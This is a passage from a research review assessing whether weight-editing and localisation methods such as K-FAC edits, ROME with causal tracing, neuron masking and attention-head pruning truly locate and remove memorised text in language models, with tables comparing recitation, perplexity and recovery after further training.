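If changing certain weights adds or removes knowledge, those weights affect what the model writes, but they may not hold the knowledge. To show that they do, researchers also need evidence that equally disruptive changes to other weights leave the knowledge intact, and that removed knowledge stays gone when someone alters the prompt or trains the model further. Most of the evidence on K-FAC edits concerns only the effect of changing the chosen weights.

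That effect proves little on its own, because information passes through many weights on its way to the output. For example, a chain of two weights has the output $w_2w_1x$. If $w_2$ is 1 from the start and training raises $w_1$ from 0 to 3, an input of 1 gives the answer 3. Only $w_1$ learned anything, but setting either weight to zero removes the answer, and doubling either one changes it to 6. Someone who edited only $w_2$ would see the edit fully succeed and might wrongly conclude that $w_2$ stored the answer.

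### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found this problem in ROME, a real editing method. Meng and colleagues had based ROME's choice of layer on causal tracing, which first adds random noise to the tokens that name a subject. The noise usually makes the model's original answer much less likely. In the Space Needle example, it lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. If restoring a layer's activations brings the answer back, that layer appears to hold the fact.

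Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, restoring five MLP layers at a time. They also used ROME to replace each fact at nine layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability it achieved. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. It should have been positive if tracing finds where the model stores a fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, tracing alone explained 1.6 percent, and the two together explained 94.8 percent.

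The ROME result is weaker evidence against tracing than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and with other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

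Hase and colleagues suggest that a model gathers information about a subject over many layers, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing identifies activations that carry a fact, but not necessarily the weights an editor should change. The same caution applies to the activation ratios that Merullo and colleagues measured in OLMo-2. However, Hase and colleagues compared whole layers, so their result does not show whether curvature finds the right directions within a matrix.

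Researchers later asked the same question about removal. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on methods that restrict unlearning to selected weights, and concluded that one cannot assume this restriction makes removal effective. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They select components by the mechanism each one implements, and argue that this makes unlearning more robust. Both conclusions could be right if success depends on how researchers choose the location.

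### Text planted in known weights

Nobody knows in advance where a pretrained model stores a passage, so Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, trained new text into neurons they had chosen. They used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked 0.1 or 1 percent of the columns of the MLP down matrices at random and trained only those columns until the model had memorised the sentence. Each column belongs to one neuron, so they could count how many of the chosen neurons a localisation method found.

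All five methods tested did far better than guessing. The best, Hard Concrete, trains a mask that switches off as many neurons as possible while the model still recites the sentence. When the sentence was planted in 0.1 percent of the neurons, this method's top 0.5 percent included more than 80 percent of them in three of the four models, compared with 0.5 percent for a random selection. But because the selection was five times as large as the planted set, at least four fifths of the selected neurons were outside that set.

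Chang and colleagues then tested passages that models had memorised in ordinary pretraining. They deleted the neurons selected for one passage and measured how many of its tokens the model still predicted correctly, given the correct preceding text. The table shows the results of deleting 0.5 percent of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B.

| Method of selection | Target passage (percentage points) | Other memorised passages (percentage points) | Rise in perplexity |
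|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 | 0.37 |
| Activation size | −26.8 | −8.1 | 0.45 |
| Random neurons | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.02 |

The edits mainly affected the target passage, whereas general damage would have affected all the passages. This is better evidence of localisation than the comparison with random neurons, because deleting random neurons hardly disturbed the model and so does not show what an equally damaging edit would have done.

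The selections were still not specific to single passages. In GPT-2-XL, deleting the neurons for one mailing address often damaged other addresses, and there was similar overlap among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The methods may have been imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts. Another of the five methods ranked each neuron by the effect of deleting it alone, but did not choose the best groups to delete. The K-FAC edit also ranks its components one at a time, so it may miss joint effects too.

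In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted text on a larger scale to test unlearning. They continued training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with invented personal details. The ordinary text could change every weight. They divided the invented people into six groups, and each group's details could change only its own randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights. After unlearning details from three groups, they scored how well the changes in the weights identified the weights assigned to those groups, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance.

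For email addresses in the smaller model, the unlearning method SimNPO suppressed the answers almost as well as an "oracle" method restricted to the correct weights. But SimNPO's location score was 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the oracle. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, another method that confines its changes to selected parts of the network, scored no better than SimNPO. An unlearning method can therefore change a model's answers without concentrating its edits on the weights where those answers were learned.

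This benchmark would not suit K-FAC. A curvature component $uv^\top$ usually changes every weight in its matrix, so even with accurate curvature estimates, a K-FAC edit could not change only a scattered 5 percent of the weights. A suitable benchmark would plant text in chosen directions, which could show whether K-FAC finds planted text but not where ordinary training stores text.

### Late layers, early layers and attention heads

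For text memorised in ordinary training, different methods point to different parts of the network. Merullo and colleagues suppressed recitation by editing MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* finds the lower layers most involved in the Pythia models. For 64 memorised passages per model, at checkpoints throughout training, it estimates how much a training step on a passage would lower the loss on that passage, and divides the effect among the model's parts. The effect was spread across the network but was largest in the lower layers, where the passages were also most sensitive to changes.

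The study then set the most influential weights to zero. In Pythia-1B, zeroing about 20,000 weights, a fraction of 0.00002, stopped the model from reciting the sampled passages and raised the loss on other text by less than 0.1. However, the study used the same passages to select the weights and to test the deletion, so the result does not show that the model would stop reciting other passages too. The K-FAC edit passed a harder test in this respect, because it suppressed quotations that Merullo and colleagues had not used for tuning.

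Even within the Pythia study, the results for learning and deletion identified different parts of the model. The input embeddings had the largest influence scores, but zeroing them damaged ordinary predictions as fast as it stopped recitation. Among the other parts, training on memorised passages helped most in the MLPs, yet most of the weights selected for deletion were in attention blocks. In models of up to 1 billion weights, disabling a single attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention block, could stop recitation. Such a head is more likely to perform a step that all the passages need, such as processing the context, than to store each passage separately.

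Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, suppressed recitation by removing many attention heads. They trained a switch for each head to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They needed no memorised passages to choose the heads. In GPT-2-XL, they removed 729 of 1,200 heads, and the number of passages that the model recited from a 32-token prefix fell by 91.5 percent, from 5,540 to 473. Perplexity on WikiText improved from 10.08 to 9.16. But they measured each pruned model only on the benchmark used to choose its heads, so the effect on other abilities is unknown.

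They also removed equal numbers of random heads. The table gives the results for the two Pythia models, again with 32-token prefixes.

| Model and heads removed | Passages recited | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, none | 20,000 | 7.56 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 396 chosen | 2,875 | 7.32 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 396 random | 4,326 | 18.30 |
| Pythia-6.9B, none | 20,000 | 6.90 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 374 chosen | 3,500 | 6.73 |
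| Pythia-6.9B, 374 random | 4,751 | 17.20 |

Removing heads at random also stopped most recitation, but it harmed performance on ordinary text much more. The trained switches were therefore clearly better than random selection at finding heads that could be removed with little harm to ordinary text, but only somewhat better at finding heads that recitation depended on. (For GPT-2-XL, the paper reports identical recitation counts for random removals of 729 and 558 heads, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.) Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also chose heads using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. This produced a different selection, and removing those heads also suppressed much of the recitation.

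Some of the disagreement about location arises because each study tested only one type of component. Merullo and colleagues edited only MLP matrices, Chang and colleagues searched only MLP neurons, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro switched off only attention heads, so none of them could have found that another type mattered more. The studies also used different models, and the Pythia study mainly measured learning during training, whereas the K-FAC edit is applied to a finished model.

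The results may also reflect storage spread over many places. In that case, it is more likely that different parts of the network perform different steps, or that each adds partial support for the same next token, than that several parts hold complete copies of a passage. If the model had several complete copies, recitation should survive the deletion of one, but in these experiments it mostly did not.

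Some evidence partly supports this. Chang and colleagues compared deleting neurons across 47 layers of GPT-2-XL with deleting the same number in one layer. Spreading the deletions reduced recitation more, except when the single layer was layer 1, where deletion harmed all the memorised passages. In Pythia-2.8B, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the gap between the scores of the two highest-ranked tokens. Removing heads reduced the average gap from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorised text but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on other text, so many heads seem to strengthen the same memorised continuation.

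One could test whether the K-FAC edit removes stored text or blocks a later step by checking at which layer the next token first becomes readable from the activations. If the token is already readable at layer 22, earlier layers have retrieved it, and the edit to layers 23 to 25 only keeps it from reaching the output.

### Recitation from altered prompts

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) introduced stress tests for edits that suppress recitation. Merullo and colleagues applied the version that alters positions in the prompt and measured how many tokens the edited model recited exactly. The table compares their averages with the figures they quote for two older methods.

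| Method | Original prompts (tokens) | Altered prompts (tokens) | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 16 | 1.8 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 13 | 1.6 |
| K-FAC | 6.6 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Singular values | 6.3 | 12.8 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 4.6 | 9.8 | 5.2 | 2.1 |

Merullo and colleagues conclude that their edit is more robust than the older methods because it showed a smaller increase in tokens, but the increase is proportionally larger. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the older figures come from another study and recitations that start longer have less room to double. The safest conclusion is that the K-FAC edit still allowed much less recitation after the prompts changed, but was about as sensitive to the change as singular value truncation and BalancedSubnet, with no visible advantage from curvature.

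The test also shows that the edit did not erase everything. Altering a prompt does not change the weights, so any extra memorised text must come from weights that the edit left in place. Some matching tokens may be lucky guesses, which one could measure by giving the same prompts to a similar model that had never seen the passages. The number of matching tokens also varied widely between passages. For the K-FAC edit with the original prompts, the standard deviation was 8.6 tokens, larger than the average.

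### What returns after further training

Merullo and colleagues do not claim that their edit fully removes memories, and they expect memorised text to resurface if someone trains the model further. Evidence from other methods supports this. Further training brought back much of what K-FADE had suppressed, although reapplying the old update suppressed it again. Boglioni and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 in which unlearned knowledge returned in the same way. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) offers a possible reason. It identifies weight vectors that encode particular concepts in two language models, and finds that existing unlearning methods barely change them. The methods mostly stop the model from using these vectors, whereas deleting the vectors removes the associated knowledge and makes it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

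*LACUNA* tests more directly whether editing the right weights makes removal last. After unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues trained the models to answer questions about other invented people. They then questioned each model up to 200 times about each of 100 forgotten people and counted how many people's details it revealed at least once. AlphaEdit and MemFlex left many email addresses recoverable, SimNPO left fewer, and the oracle method left the fewest. But SimNPO matched the oracle on phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, though it had scored poorly on location for email addresses.

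Location therefore seems to help but is not the only thing that matters. The comparison also doesn't control for training objective, which differs between the methods along with the weights they change. Running the oracle's objective on a random set of weights of the same size would show how much of the oracle's durability comes from location.

The K-FAC edit changes only six of the 96 MLP matrices in OLMo-2 7B and none of the attention matrices. If the rest of the model still holds information about the memorised passages, a little training could make the model recite them again. One could test this by training the edited model on half of the passages it used to recite and checking whether it starts reciting the other half. As a control, a similar model that had never seen any of the passages should receive the same training. If only the edited model recites the other half, it must have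 kept information about those passages.

### Which controls are missing

Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet and singular value truncation but did not report removing random components. Bernstein and colleagues compared exact-curvature projections with random directions, but only in small networks, and the benefit depended on the layer.

A random control for the language model could start from the change that the K-FAC edit made, $D=W_{\text{edited}}-W$, and turn it in random directions:

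$$D_{\text{random}}=t\,R_1DR_2 .$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are random rotations, and $t$ sets the strength. With $t=1$, the random change has the same rank and squared length as the K-FAC edit. It would probably harm performance on ordinary text more, because the K-FAC edit avoids directions in which the loss rises steeply. That result would confirm that curvature identifies what can be removed with little effect on ordinary text, but it would provide little evidence about memorised passages.

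A fairer comparison would lower $t$ until both edits gave the same perplexity. If the model could then recite many more passages after the random edit than after the K-FAC edit, flat directions would matter more to recitation than their effect on ordinary text suggests. If not, the fact that recitation is easily disrupted would be enough to explain the K-FAC result.

The choice of layers needs a similar comparison. Merullo and colleagues tried early, middle and late layers of OLMo-2 but report results only for the best setting. Recitation and perplexity for every setting they tried would show whether many other layers work nearly as well as layers 23 to 25. They may already have most of this data.
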